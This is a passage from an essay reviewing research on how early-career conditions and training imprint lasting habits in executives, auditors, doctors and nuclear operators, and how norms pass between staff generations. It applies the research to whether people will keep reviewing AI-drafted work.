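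Unlike a recession, generative AI has not gone away, so there is no later cohort that started work under the old conditions to compare with people who started in 2024. The closest substitute is probably a comparison between employers in the same year, since some of them blocked the software.

### Chief executives who turned 24 in a recession

Schoar and Zuo (2017), in *Shaped by Booms and Busts*, found that managers who entered the labour market in a recession became chief executives sooner than others, but at smaller firms, and ran those firms more conservatively.

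They began with the chief executives of current and former members of the S&P 1500, a broad index of listed American companies, between 1992 and 2010. They found some biographical information for over 5,300 of them, and could reconstruct the careers of 2,058 from the first job onwards with no gap longer than three years. The analysis of management style needed less biography, and used 4,152 executives who had each run a company for at least three years. They left out banks, insurers, property firms and regulated utilities.

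Schoar and Zuo counted an executive as a "recession CEO" if he or she turned 24 in a recession year, as dated by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which keeps the standard record of American business cycles. The most common age for a first full-time job in their sample was 24. They didn't use the year each executive actually started work because people who can afford to wait may put off looking for a job until a recession ends, and those people may well differ from the rest. About a fifth of the 2,058 executives were recession CEOs by this measure. Only 21% of those whose starting age was known had started at exactly 24, so the label must be wrong for quite a few of them, and the estimates are probably somewhat too small as a result.

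They then compared executives born in the same decade, to control for long-run changes in how careers work. The average executive took 22 years to reach the top job, and those who had turned 24 in a recession got there about a year and a half sooner. These recession-era executives were more likely to have started at a private firm and less likely to have started at one of ten companies known for producing chief executives, including General Electric, IBM and Procter & Gamble. The companies they eventually ran had sales about 20% lower.

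To study management style, Schoar and Zuo compared each company with itself over time, so their estimates come only from companies that switched between recession CEOs and other CEOs. They also controlled for conditions in each industry in each year. The table gives their main estimates beside the average for all companies and years in the sample, and the last column divides each estimate by that average.

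| Company policy | Average | Change under a recession CEO | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 8.0% of assets | −0.4 points | about −5% |
| Research and development | 3.7% of assets | −0.4 points | about −11% |
| Selling, general and administrative costs | 29.4% of assets | −1.2 points | about −4% |
| Debt | 16.1% of the company's market value | −0.8 points | about −5% |
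| Sales growth | 15.8% a year | −1.6 points | about −10% |
| Effective tax rate | 21.9% of profits | +1.7 points | about +8% |

These companies' share prices were also less volatile. Their profitability was no different, so nothing here suggests that starting a career in a recession makes someone a better or worse chief executive.

These effects are statistically significant but small. The 0.4-point difference in capital expenditure compares with a standard deviation of 8.4 points across companies and years. Recession CEOs held less cash, though a cautious manager would normally hold more. Schoar and Zuo suggest that this may have to do with tax, since companies often hold cash abroad to avoid tax at home and recession CEOs seem to avoid tax less, but they leave the question open.

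The executives made these decisions, on average, about twenty years after the first jobs that may have shaped them. They behaved no differently in later recessions than in better years, which Schoar and Zuo take as a sign that a style stays fairly fixed once formed. Starting work at the peak of a boom had no measurable effect on any outcome Schoar and Zuo studied. This is slightly at odds with Tilcsik's finding that people who joined a firm in very good times did worse later, although he measured individual performance inside two firms and they used company accounts.

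#### Lean times, or a small first employer

A recession could shape a future manager in two ways. A trainee in 1975 might learn to be frugal because every employer was cutting costs. Or she might join a small private company because the large listed one she wanted to work for wasn't hiring, and learn different things there. Schoar and Zuo call these the general and the firm-specific channels.

They separated the two by holding constant the size of the first employer and whether it was private. The recession effect then shrank, as it should if recessions matter mainly by sending people to different employers. The gap in the size of the companies the executives ended up running fell by nearly half and was no longer statistically significant. The head start in reaching the top fell by about a quarter, and the gap in first-year pay fell by 17%.

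Their abstract makes a stronger claim, attributing the recession effects largely to the first job. But they applied the control only to careers, not to management style, which is unfortunately the half of the question that matters for habits. The figures therefore don't show whether recession CEOs borrow less because they started at small firms or because they started in hard times. If the first employer accounts for most of the effect, 2023 is a poor dividing line, because a recruit who joined a strict firm in 2024 may resemble an older colleague more than she resembles someone her own age who joined a lax one.

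Selection could also affect the results, because Schoar and Zuo studied only people who became chief executives, and a recession might change who gets that far. They found that about as many future chief executives came from recession years as from normal ones, and that the two groups had similar numbers of degrees. There was no detectable difference in how many had attended an Ivy League university, although that estimate is very imprecise. Some recessions coincided with wars in which young men were drafted, so they also checked that military service didn't explain the results. They acknowledge that the groups might still differ in unrecorded ways.

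Even if recessions do make managers cautious, it isn't obvious what kind of reviewers those managers would be. A chief executive who learned thrift in 1975 might insist on reading every contract herself, or she might cut selling, general and administrative costs, which usually include the salaries of accountants and internal auditors. Auditors who started in downturns are a better test, because checking is their job.

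### Children of the Depression and veterans of the war

The Great Depression was a much bigger shock than any recession in Schoar and Zuo's data. In *Overconfidence and Early-life Experiences*, Malmendier, Tate and Yan (2011) studied whether growing up during it affected how chief executives later financed their companies. Their main data cover 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994, and they counted chief executives as "Depression babies" if they were born between 1920 and 1929.

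Malmendier and colleagues measured executives' reluctance to borrow with a ratio called the kink. Interest payments reduce a company's tax bill, so a company with steady profits gives up tax savings if it borrows very little. Up to some amount of interest, each extra dollar is almost certain to save tax; beyond that, the company may not have enough profit to deduct it from. The kink is that amount divided by the interest the company actually pays, so a higher kink means more cautious borrowing. A company that pays $10 million in interest and could pay $30 million before the tax benefit started to fall has a kink of 3.

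The average kink was 3.9, on a scale that stops at 8. It was about 0.5 higher under Depression babies, or 13% of the average, after the researchers controlled for the executive's age, time in the job and many company characteristics. They considered the age control particularly important because the Depression babies were mostly in their fifties and sixties at the time, and older managers might borrow less anyway. The Depression babies did not make up for their lower borrowing by selling shares. Those who borrowed most cautiously also tended to raise the least money from shareholders, as one would expect of people who didn't trust financial markets.

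That comparison is between companies, though, and a company that avoids debt may look for a chief executive who also prefers to avoid it. When the researchers compared executives within the same company, the Depression result was less robust. They suggest that a board can see a candidate's age and may match it to the company's preferences, which is harder with less visible traits.

It's also doubtful whether the Depression study's finding counts as career imprinting. Someone born in 1925 was a child for most of the Depression and took a first job during or after the Second World War. Someone born in 1910, who looked for work at the bottom of the slump, falls outside the study's group. There can't have been many such people still running companies in 1980, but they are the ones a theory about first jobs would apply to. Schoar and Zuo argue that the timing of a person's entry into work matters,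 rather than their upbringing, and that the Depression study's sample was too small to separate the two.

Malmendier and colleagues also studied chief executives who had served in the armed forces. Of the 285 executives whose relevant biography they could find, 64 had served. These veterans ran companies with more debt than their predecessors or successors in the same job did. The difference was 13% of the average debt level, though only marginally significant. Nearly all of it came from veterans of the Second World War, whose companies had debt 25% above the average. The twelve veterans of Korea and eight of Vietnam showed no significant difference, though one would be very hard to detect in groups that small.

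People who volunteer for the army may already be bold, but this is less of a problem when studying veterans of the war because many of them were drafted. Some selection remains, since the army also turned people away, and a man of the right age who didn't serve may have been unusual himself. The researchers wonder whether victory helps explain the link between service and higher debt, because a later sample again found it for veterans of that war in particular.

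Men born in the early 1920s could easily have grown up in the Depression, which was associated with cautious borrowing, and fought in World War II, which was associated with bold borrowing. Neither experience alone is enough to describe that generation of managers. People who started work before 2023 are even more varied, and having started without AI is only one part of their background.

### What business schools stopped teaching

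Business schools, unlike recessions and wars, teach deliberately, and what they taught about corporate diversification changed over several generations of students. Jung and Shin (2018) explain in *Business School Really Does Influence How Students Make Decisions Later On* that they chose to study diversification because scholars' views of it had changed so drastically.

Diversification here means buying companies in unrelated businesses, as when a maker of telephone equipment buys a hotel chain. It was once a respectable strategy. Then financial economists brought agency theory into business schools. The theory treats managers as agents of the shareholders, but agents who may put their own interests first. On this view, a manager who buys a hotel chain is probably expanding the company for personal benefit, since shareholders who want to own hotels can buy hotel shares themselves.

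Jung and Shin (2019), in *Learning Not to Diversify*, followed the chief executives of 640 large American corporations from 1985 to 2015. Those who had earned an MBA before the 1970s pursued diversification. The next cohort of MBAs, who had been taught agency theory, refrained from it. The change in teaching took nearly twenty years to affect companies because the students needed that long to become chief executives. A 2016 conference version of the paper presents this delay as part of the reason diversification declined so slowly despite mounting evidence against it.

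Age, period and cohort effects are hard to separate here. Executives with later degrees were also younger in any given year, and they ran companies later, when investors had turned against conglomerates and any chief executive would have hesitated to build one. The teaching changed once and didn't reverse, so no later group of students learned the old doctrine again. Plenty of executives never went to business school, and they provide a useful comparison because they lived through the same years. A difference between MBAs and non-MBAs that appears only after the teaching changed is hard to attribute to the period. It could still reflect a change in who applied, since a school that becomes known for mathematical finance will attract people who like the subject.

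Jung and Shin also found that the effect of the MBA depended on how much discretion the chief executive had. This makes sense if the education affects the firm through the chief executive's own decisions, because one who must follow a controlling family's wishes has little chance to act on what she learned in business school.

Schoar and Zuo tested whether recession CEOs made fewer acquisitions or ran companies with fewer lines of business, and generally found no effect. These CEOs seem to have become tight with money in general, whereas executives influenced in the classroom took away a view about one kind of deal. This is modest evidence that an early influence affects roughly the kind of behavior it concerned. If so, a trainee taught to compare invoices with delivery notes may do so for decades without becoming more careful about contracts.

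The delay also suggests how slowly replacement, the fourth link in the argument, would work at the top of large companies. If it still takes 22 years on average to become a chief executive, someone who started in 2024 would become one in about 2046. Team leaders turn over much faster.

### Whether managers have a style of their own

All of these studies assume that who runs a company matters. Some economists doubt this, or at least doubt that the usual methods can show it.

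The usual method goes back to Bertrand and Schoar (2003), who, as Schoar and Zuo recount, found large and persistent differences in style between individual executives. It follows executives who have worked at more than one company. Researchers take each company's borrowing in each year and subtract what is normal for that company and that year. The amount left over while a given person was there is that person's manager fixed effect. Someone who borrowed 5 points more than usual at a steel company and then did the same at an airline seems to have a taste for debt.

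However, boards may choose chief executives for a purpose. Suppose the airline's directors had already decided to borrow for new aircraft and looked for someone comfortable with debt. Debt would rise after the appointment, but it would have risen under any competent person they picked.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, in *Managers with and without Style* (2013), tried to separate a chief executive's personal style from a board's decision to change course. They looked at departures that boards hadn't planned, such as a death or serious illness. If individual style matters, a company's policies should shift more after these departures than in ordinary years, because one person's tastes have replaced another's. They found no unusual amount of change. Policies did change a lot after departures that were tied to the company's own situation, such as when the board fired the chief executive. The changes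 seem to follow the board's decision more than the new chief executive's personal style.

This doesn't quite mean that executives are interchangeable, because the same researchers found larger changes where a board was likely to have more candidates to choose from. That is consistent with executives differing in style, boards knowing this, and style affecting company policy mostly when the board wants it to.

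Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) questioned whether manager fixed effects can be replicated and whether the tests for them could ever come out negative. If a company's debt drifts from 10% to 30% of its value over ten years, for reasons unrelated to who runs it, a manager who ran it for the first five years will look like a cautious borrower and one who ran it for the last five will look like a bold one. Company policies often drift like this, and a standard test that treats each year as independent evidence will find the difference significant. Researchers can check for this problem by assigning executives to companies they never ran and repeating the calculation. If style effects still appear, the test was not detecting style. Jarosiewicz and Ross concluded that significant manager fixed effects are weak evidence that managers have styles at all.

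Schoar and Zuo are less exposed to this criticism than Bertrand and Schoar were. They don't estimate a separate number for each executive. They estimate one number for everybody who turned 24 in a recession, so a company's drift can mislead them only if it happens to line up with its executives' birth years. They also ran a fake version of their own study. They handed out the recession label at random, in the right proportion, re-ran every calculation and did this 1,000 times. For capital expenditure, only seven of the 1,000 random versions gave a result as strong as the real one in either direction. (Their description leaves it unclear whether they drew the random label once for each executive or afresh each year. Drawing it once per executive would be the tougher check, since a real executive keeps the same birth year throughout.)

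Schoar and Zuo only partly answer the argument about boards. They found no significant change in company policy in the year before a recession CEO arrived, so the company hadn't already started to cut back. They take this to mean that the change needed a new person to carry it out, even if the board had wanted it. But a board that decides to change course will often appoint the new chief executive at the same time, so there would be no earlier change to find. Schoar and Zuo accept that their estimates probably mix what the executives did with what the companies needed. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Recession CEOs Have an Edge*, they report that share prices rose on average when companies announced the appointment of a recession CEO. Investors thought the appointment was good news, but this is just as compatible with a board making a sensible choice.

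The board's role can explain why companies became more cautious after appointing certain people, but not why so many of those people were 24 in a recession. Directors who want a cost-cutter look at a candidate's record, and few check whether she turned 24 in a recession. If they still appoint a disproportionate number of people who started work in recessions, those people must differ from other candidates in some way that shows in their records. They may have learned thrift, or recessions may have selected for thriftier people.

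The claim that starting a career in hard times is associated with lasting differences between managers holds up fairly well against the objections, though the effects are small and selection is never quite ruled out. The claim that these managers then change their companies on their own initiative holds up much less well. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce can't exclude it, since a shift of 0.4% of assets would be easy to miss amid the normal variation in company spending. But the safer reading is that a manager's early habits show when whoever appointed her wants them or leaves her room to use them. A chief executive who learned to have everything checked twice may believe in doing so until she retires and still approve an AI system that nobody checks, because the board hired her to cut costs.

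## Whether early training shapes how strictly people check

Auditors provide a more direct test than chief executives because their job is to check other people's figures, and each audit leaves a record of what they changed. *Long-Term Impact of Economic Conditions on Auditors' Judgment* (He, Kothari and colleagues, 2018) examined whether auditors who started work in an economic downturn check more strictly years later, as partners in charge of audits. The data covered 8,163 Chinese audits from 2006 to 2011, with personal details of the partners and the corrections that came out of each audit.

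### What a strict auditor does differently

Accountants call these corrections audit adjustments. Suppose a company gives its auditor draft accounts showing a profit of 50 million yuan. The auditor finds that 8 million of it comes from goods that didn't leave the warehouse until January, so the company publishes a profit of 42 million. The 8 million difference is an audit adjustment. It results from review, like a second signatory's refusal to release a payment.

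If a company won't change its figures, or the auditor can't get the evidence she needs, the partner can issue a modified opinion, which is a published report with a reservation in it. Investors tend to read this as a warning, so it takes some nerve to give one to a paying client.

Audit partners who had started their careers in a downturn made adjustments more often than other partners, especially if the downturn had been severe. When an audit produced no adjustment, they were more likely to issue a modified opinion. The companies they audited were also less likely to misstate their accounts or face action from the regulator. *How Economic Conditions Affect Auditors' Judgment*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it supports the claim that these partners are stricter but doesn't show by how much.

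More adjustments could simply mean that downturn partners had clients with worse accounts. The later misstatements help rule this out, as shown by the invented example below, where each partner audits 100 companies.

| Partner | Drafts with an error | Share of errors the partner gets corrected | Adjustments | Errors left in published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
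| Stricter, with similar clients | 40 | 75% | 30 | 10 |
| Ordinary, with worse clients | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |

The second and third partners both make 30 adjustments, but only the stricter one leaves fewer errors behind. In a study by He and colleagues, more adjustments went with fewer misstatements, which fits the stricter partner. The measure of misstatements is imperfect because regulators catch only some of them.

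Partners who started in bad times seem to check figures more closely in general. Their extra adjustments both raised and lowered profits, and included small changes as well as large ones. If these partners were just gloomy, most of the extra adjustments would have lowered profits.

Longer hours were not the main reason for the result. Downturn partners billed slightly more hours, for no higher fees, but the result held after controlling for hours. It was also no weaker in big audit firms, which have standard procedures meant to make partners' audits similar. Partners can evidently follow the same procedures and still differ in how readily they question a client's answer.

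### What a downturn might teach a trainee

He and colleagues describe the trait as professional scepticism, which in auditing means a questioning attitude towards the evidence a client supplies. They suggest two ways a downturn could produce it. A company's results are harder to judge in bad times, and its executives face more pressure to make them look better, so a trainee sees more doubtful figures. She may also notice that her firm values people who catch such figures and try to become one of them.

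They also found that auditors who entered the profession when their exposure to investigations of failed audits was unusually high were more sceptical than their peers. A trainee who has watched investigators go through a colleague's working papers has learned what can happen when a file goes unread, before she has much experience to weigh against it. This suggests that the consequences trainees see in their first years matter as well as what they are taught. The auditors' later career paths also explained part of the difference, much as the first employer did for chief executives who began their careers in recessions.

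The partners in the study still behaved differently after living through better economic years, so the effect outlasted the conditions that produced it. But they were still working in auditing, which continued to require scepticism, so the study can't show whether the habit survives a move out of the profession.

A similar study in Iraq, *Long-term effect of economic status on auditors' professional skepticism*, reports that the economic climate at the start of an auditor's career affected later judgments. It lists 759 businesses on the Iraq Stock Exchange from 2011 to 2021, but these are probably yearly records, since 69 companies over eleven years would give exactly that number. The study is weak evidence, though it points the same way.

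### Whether downturns recruit stricter people

Audit firms may have more applicants to choose from in a downturn, and they could pick the more sceptical ones. He and colleagues reply that an employer can't see scepticism in a 22-year-old and has to hire on things it can see. They therefore compared auditors hired in downturns with the others on whether they had a degree, their university's reputation, whether they had studied accounting, Chinese Communist Party membership, and sex, and found no systematic differences.

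Comparing auditors hired in downturns with those hired in good years accounts fairly well for employers' choices, but less well for recruits' choices. A confident graduate who would have gone into banking in a good year may go into auditing in a bad one, with the same degree from the same university as the other recruits. The comparison also doesn't account for people who leave before becoming partners. If impatient people leave auditing as soon as the economy recovers, the remaining downturn recruits will be more patient as a group, even if their first job changed none of them.

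A company with something to hide may also press its audit firm for a lenient partner, a practice known as opinion shopping. If such companies tended to end up with partners who had started in good times, those partners' clients would have more misstatements partly because they were worse clients. He and colleagues accept that this complicates their results, and they claim a link rather than a proven cause. They also point out that seeking out these partners makes sense only if they really are more lenient. It would therefore exaggerate the difference between partners without creating it.

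For anyone staffing an audit firm, it hardly matters whether training or selection explains why some auditors are stricter. He et al. suggest that after a long boom, a region could run short of sceptical auditors. This could happen without anyone relaxing a rule or deciding to check less, because strict partners would retire and the people promoted after them would have started their careers when there was less to be suspicious about.

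### A measured disposition and its effect

He and colleagues inferred scepticism from what partners did. A study in Belgium measured it separately by surveying partners, then looked at whether they issued going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not be able to stay in business. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, the study covered 136 partners and 19,200 yearly records of financially distressed companies from 2008 to 2017. It defined scepticism as a natural tendency to question evidence and put off reaching a conclusion.

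About 26% of the distressed companies received a going-concern opinion. Highly sceptical partners issued this warning to investors about 2.6 percentage points more often, or roughly 28% of the time compared with 25%. The difference is modest, but it matters to anyone about to lend to one of those companies.

The effect was larger among partners with experience in more industries and among those with more clients. The researchers treat broad experience as a sign of competence and having many clients as a sign of independence, since a partner with many clients depends less on any one of them. This matches the earlier distinction between skill, disposition and authority. A suspicious partner who doesn't understand the shipping business may not know what to ask, and one who depends on a single large client may ask the right question but accept a poor answer.

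All the records come from 136 people who answered a survey, so the evidence is weaker than the number of records suggests. The study also treats scepticism as a trait and doesn't address where it came from, and the partners might already have had it at school. The Belgian evidence therefore supports only the last step in the argument about formation, that a checker's disposition changes what happens to the work she checks.

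Strict decisions can also come from less admirable traits. In *Partner Narcissism in a Private Market Setting*, Kerckhofs studied 795 Belgian partners over the same years and estimated each one's narcissism from the size of their signature. The more narcissistic partners were also more likely to issue going-concern opinions to distressed companies. Signature size is a rough measure of personality, but the finding is a reason for caution about He and colleagues' study, because a record of adjustments doesn't show whether a partner overruled clients out of doubt about their figures or just because they enjoyed it.

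### How fast an imprint fades among doctors

American doctors provide the best evidence on how long an imprint lasts. After medical school they spend several years in residency, which is supervised hospital training, and then many of them move. Some regions spend far more per patient than others without getting clearly better results. In a 2014 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Candice Chen and colleagues examined whether doctors keep the spending patterns of the region where they trained.

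The study measures spending, which is not the same as checking. A doctor who orders a second scan may be careful, wasteful, or worried about being sued, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study is still relevant because it compares doctors who finished training at different times, which shows roughly how quickly a habit learned early wears off.

The researchers used claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers Americans over 65. Their data covered 2,851 primary care doctors and 491,948 patients, according to the American Medical Association's *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns*. More than half of the doctors who trained in a low-spending region later worked in one, and nearly 70% of those who trained in a high-spending region later worked in a high-spending one. These doctors can't show whether habits from training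 persist, because their current surroundings could also explain how they practice. The same problem applies to a partner who has spent a whole career at one strict audit firm.

George Washington University's *Doctors Trained in Higher Expenditure Regions Continue to Spend More* (2014) reports that, among doctors working in high-spending regions, those who had also trained in one spent $9,482 a year per patient, nearly $2,000 more than those who had trained in low-spending regions. Across all the doctors, the average gap between those trained in high-spending and low-spending regions was $1,847. It fell to $522, or about 7%, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, doctors and communities. Those differences therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the original gap.

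The size of the gap depended heavily on how long ago the doctor had trained.

| Years since residency | Gap between doctors trained in high-spending and low-spending regions |
|---|---|
| Up to 7 | $2,434 per patient, or 29% |
| 8 to 15 | Smaller, but still present |
| 16 to 19 | Not statistically distinguishable from zero |

This is imprint decay. A simple formula gives a feel for the speed, although it is an illustration and not part of the study. Suppose the gap halves every h years, and take year 4 as the middle of the first group:

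gap in year t = 29% × 2^(−(t − 4)/h)

Suppose also that the study would have missed any gap smaller than 5%. For the gap to drop below that by about year 17.5, the middle of the last group, h, the time the habit takes to lose half its strength, can be no more than about 5.3 years. With h at 5.3 years, the gap in the middle group would be around 11%, and the habit would lose most of its strength in fifteen years.

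This speed is best treated as a rough guess. The 7% average is hard to reconcile with 29% in the first group unless fewer than about a quarter of the doctors were in that group, or the researchers adjusted the two figures differently. The study also compared different doctors instead of following the same ones, so a difference between cohorts could look like fading. For example, the last group finished training in the early 1990s, when training in expensive and cheap regions may have been more alike.

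#### Time, or new surroundings

Fitzhugh Mullan, the study's senior author, said in an interview with Commins (2014), in *Physicians Trained in High-Cost Regions Spend More*, that the finding had surprised his team, and that doctors gradually become part of the culture of the place where they work. On his account, the habit fades because the doctors around them practise differently, not because they get older. A doctor who trained in Boston and stayed there would therefore keep the habit, and it would start to fade only if she moved.

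Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, provide a better test because they measured the same people twice. They studied specialists in internal medicine who took their first certifying exam in 2002 and another about ten years later, focusing on 2,714 who had moved to a new region after training. Some questions had a correct answer that was also the least intensive option, such as waiting to see whether a symptom clears up. The score on these questions measures whether a doctor knows when to hold back on treatment.

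Among doctors with the same starting score, those who had moved to the regions with the most intensive medicine went on to do worse than those who had moved to the least intensive. The gap was 0.22 standard deviations, which put them at about the 44th percentile instead of the 53rd. It narrowed to 0.18 after adjusting for the doctors' characteristics and type of practice. Each doctor saw about 16 such questions, so the gap is tiny, at around half a question.

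Still, all these doctors had spent the same ten years away from training, so if time alone wore down what they had learned, it shouldn't have mattered where they went. Among the 1,146 who stayed where they had trained, the region made no difference to the later score once the researchers adjusted for the first one, as one would expect if the region had already had its effect during residency. But the movers chose their destinations, and doctors in intensive regions also did worse on the examination as a whole, so the difference may reflect something broader than a change of habit.

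If people's surroundings cause early habits to fade, then no matter when managers trained before AI started their careers, their habits began to fade when their work changed, in about 2023. A manager who started in 1995 would still have had her review habits in 2015 if everyone in her office still reviewed work. She would now be only a few years into the period in which doctors' habits faded.

Phillips, Holmboe and colleagues (2021), in *Purposeful Imprinting in Graduate Medical Education*, write that the imprint on costs lasts at least 16 to 19 years after training. They cite Chen's study, which Phillips co-authored, and a later study by Phillips. But Chen's study found no detectable difference at 16 to 19 years, so it can't be the basis for the claim.

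One study found that doctors who trained in better obstetric programmes had fewer complications among their own patients later, but Phillips's own research found no such lasting effect on the quality of chronic disease care. The commentary by Phillips and colleagues suggests this is because trainees see many deliveries but have fewer chances to watch someone manage diabetes well. If that's right, a trainee is more likely to pick up a habit of review at a firm where reviewers return files every day than at one that holds a thorough review once a quarter.

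### The nuclear navy after Three Mile Island

A doctor who moves on her own seems to gradually practise more like the doctors around her. The officers who left the US nuclear navy for civil power stations differed because many with the same training entered one industry, and some gained the authority to change it.

The navy had run reactors in submarines since the 1950s under Admiral Hyman Rickover. Crews followed written procedures step by step, and inspectors regularly came aboard to test the crews. In March 1979 a civil reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and partly melted. That December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and chose Eugene Wilkinson to run it. He was a retired vice-admiral who had been the first commander of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine.

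INPO sent teams to examine each plant and rated it from 1, the best, to 4. This looks much like a naval inspection, and the resemblance is probably not a coincidence. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews, describes how far the industry's safety standards and management changed after the Three Mile Island accident. Rees describes safety practices before the accident as appalling.

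Former navy men had been working in civil plants for years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which is a problem for any explanation that credits the officers' early training. The operators on shift that morning had come through the navy's nuclear programme. Both there and in their civil training, they had learned never to let the pressuriser fill up with water. The pressuriser is a tank that keeps the coolant under pressure with a cushion of steam. When their instruments showed it filling, they cut back the emergency cooling water, while coolant was escaping through a valve that had stuck open. They applied a rule from their training in a situation it didn't fit, much as InsurCo's experienced adjusters did with their old firms' ways of handling customers.

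Before 1979, the industry had no body like INPO, which evaluated every plant and made a bad result unpleasant for the people in charge. INPO kept its ratings from the public, but chief executives heard at private meetings how their plants compared with everyone else's. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the ratings when setting premiums. INPO was backed by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down. Companies had a strong reason to accept all this, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against the rest. Rees treats INPO as the main force for change and calls the arrangement communitarian regulation, meaning that the companies policed one another as members of a community.

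The officers probably supplied the method. After years of being inspected, they knew what an inspection should cover and how to tell a crew that followed a procedure from one that had merely signed it off. Rickover had also interviewed officer candidates himself and rejected many, so some of their strictness may predate their navy training. A proper test would compare plants that had many former navy staff with plants that had few, before and after 1979. Without that test, the timing suggests at most that navy habits alone hadn't made the industry careful, and that they mattered much more once INPO could embarrass a chief executive whose plant ignored them.

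## How a norm passes to the next generation of staff

Nearly all the naval officers who joined the American nuclear industry around 1979 must have retired by now. If their strictness survives in the plants, people who never served on a submarine learned it from them or from someone they taught. This transmission is the third link in the argument, and it can fail even if the officers kept their own habits.

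Norm transmission is hard to study in companies. Staff turn over slowly, rules and software often change along with the people, and researchers cannot set up identical firms and give careful managers to only half of them. Psychologists have therefore studied small groups in laboratories, replacing one member at a time so that the whole group turns over in hours instead of decades.

### Jacobs and Campbell's moving light

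In a completely dark room, a small fixed light seems to move, an illusion psychologists call the autokinetic effect. People asked how far the light moved have no real movement to judge, so they rely heavily on what others in the room say.

Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used the illusion to start a false tradition. They put collaborators posing as participants into groups and had them report aloud that the light had moved 15 or 16 inches. People who judged it without collaborators present settled on about 4 inches. After each round a real participant replaced one collaborator, until only real participants remained. Newcomers then replaced these participants in turn, with only the existing members to learn from.

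Jacobs and Campbell's experiment had six conditions, according to MacNeil and Sherif's *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*. Two were controls without collaborators. In the other four, groups had two to four members and started with one to three collaborators. Jacobs and Campbell expected that the strongest arrangement, three collaborators in a group of four, might create a tradition that lasted without weakening. Instead, answers fell back sharply towards 4 inches in all four conditions with collaborators, and the number of collaborators made little clear difference. Some exaggeration survived for several rounds after the last collaborator had gone.

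Jacobs and Campbell explained the decline as a series of small steps. Each newcomer gave answers a little lower than those of the people already in the room, and the next newcomer learned from the lowered answers. Nobody had to reject the tradition or even notice that it was changing. An office could lose a habit of review in the same way if each new manager reads slightly less than her predecessor and regards that as normal.

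Some researchers have concluded that a tradition must have some value of its own to last, because social influence alone couldn't sustain it. Review does have value, since it catches errors, but newcomers can respond only to the value they see. A manager who reads fifty sound reports in a row learns that reading takes up her afternoons, and may never learn what harm a faulty report would have done if she hadn't read it.

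### Standards that ask too much

MacNeil and Sherif suspected that Jacobs and Campbell had chosen an unusually fragile tradition. People answering alone spread their answers over about 7 inches, whereas the collaborators had answered only 15 or 16. So MacNeil and Sherif repeated the experiment with two false norms, each allowing a 7-inch range. One ran from 9 to 15 inches and the other from 15 to 21.

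Their participants were boys aged 16 to 19 who didn't know one another. They sat in groups of four, and each made 30 judgments aloud per round. Three collaborators left one at a time over the first three rounds, and eight more rounds followed with real participants only. The table shows the group's average answer and, in brackets, the share of the newest member's answers that fell inside the false range.

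| Round after the last collaborator left | Norm centred on 12 inches | Norm centred on 18 inches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 inches (93%) | 15.9 inches (55%) |
| 4 | 9.9 inches (70%) | 8.2 inches (5%) |
| 6 | 8.2 inches (29%) | 7.0 inches (0%) |
| 8 | 7.3 inches (25%) | 6.5 inches (0%) |

Groups that never had a collaborator averaged 4.6 inches in their eighth round. Both false norms were therefore fading, but the moderate one much more slowly. If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the room by the fourth round had ever sat with a collaborator, yet the newest member still gave an answer within the moderate range 70% of the time.

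From the fourth round on, the groups that had begun with the more extreme norm also gave lower answers than the others, so that norm had less lasting effect. MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups in each condition, so any single figure in the table is rough. Still, the pattern suggests that a firm that tells staff to recalculate every number in an AI-drafted report may, after some turnover, have less checking than a firm that asked them to verify only the figures a client will rely on.

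Whether a norm lasts depends on the effort it takes as well as on distance. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, in which three players each had to name a number from 0 to 10, without communicating, so that the three numbers added up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work, some much more complicated than others. The experimenters assigned each group one of them and replaced the players one by one over eleven generations. Groups with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups with an easy procedure kept it to the end, although other procedures were just as easy.

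Players evidently don't mind an arbitrary rule if it takes little effort to follow. By that reasoning, a rule requiring a second signature on a payment should last longer than one requiring someone to reread a thirty-page report, since signing takes seconds. Unfortunately, it is also easy to sign without checking the payment.

#### When conditions change around a norm

MacNeil and Sherif call a norm arbitrary to the extent that it differs from what people would settle on by themselves under present conditions. A norm can therefore become arbitrary without changing, if conditions change around it. Their example is the American army, where enlisted men used to address an officer in the third person, asking whether "the lieutenant" wanted his coffee. When civilians joined in large numbers during the Second World War, the old soldiers taught them the custom with some success. A year into the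 war, only a few old-timers still used it. Most of the new men weren't career soldiers, and they had a better chance of becoming officers themselves.

Something similar could happen to review. When a trainee wrote the first draft, a manager who read every line found mistakes often enough to justify the effort. If software writes a draft with fewer visible mistakes, newcomers won't read every line unless told to. The norm of doing so will probably fade faster than it used to, even if the few remaining errors are serious.

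### What changes when the group is an organisation

The participants in these experiments had no reason to treat their group's answer as more than the opinion of the people in it. Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, used the same moving light to test what happens when participants do have a reason. She told some participants only that they would be judging the light with another person. She asked others to think of themselves as members of an organisation, and in a third version the senior member also held a named position in it.

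The light was the same in every setting, and only who seemed to be speaking differed. The more formal the setting, the more similar the answers were from one generation to the next. People in the formal settings also kept to those answers better and gave them up less readily when someone tried to change them.

Zucker (1987) later reviewed research on what makes a practice "institutional". People experience such a practice as an external rule, and it belongs to a formal structure rather than to particular individuals. A participant who hears "twelve inches" from a stranger takes it as a guess, but if the holder of a post says it, she takes it as the way things are done, and the answer stays with the post when someone else takes over.

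If a finance director rereads reports only because she likes to, her successor can ignore that preference without noticing that it existed. He will find it harder to ignore rereading if it is in his job description, particularly if his staff send him the reports and wait for his response. But the formal setting in Zucker's experiment preserved a wrong answer, so a formal setting would presumably preserve a tradition of signing reports unread just as well.

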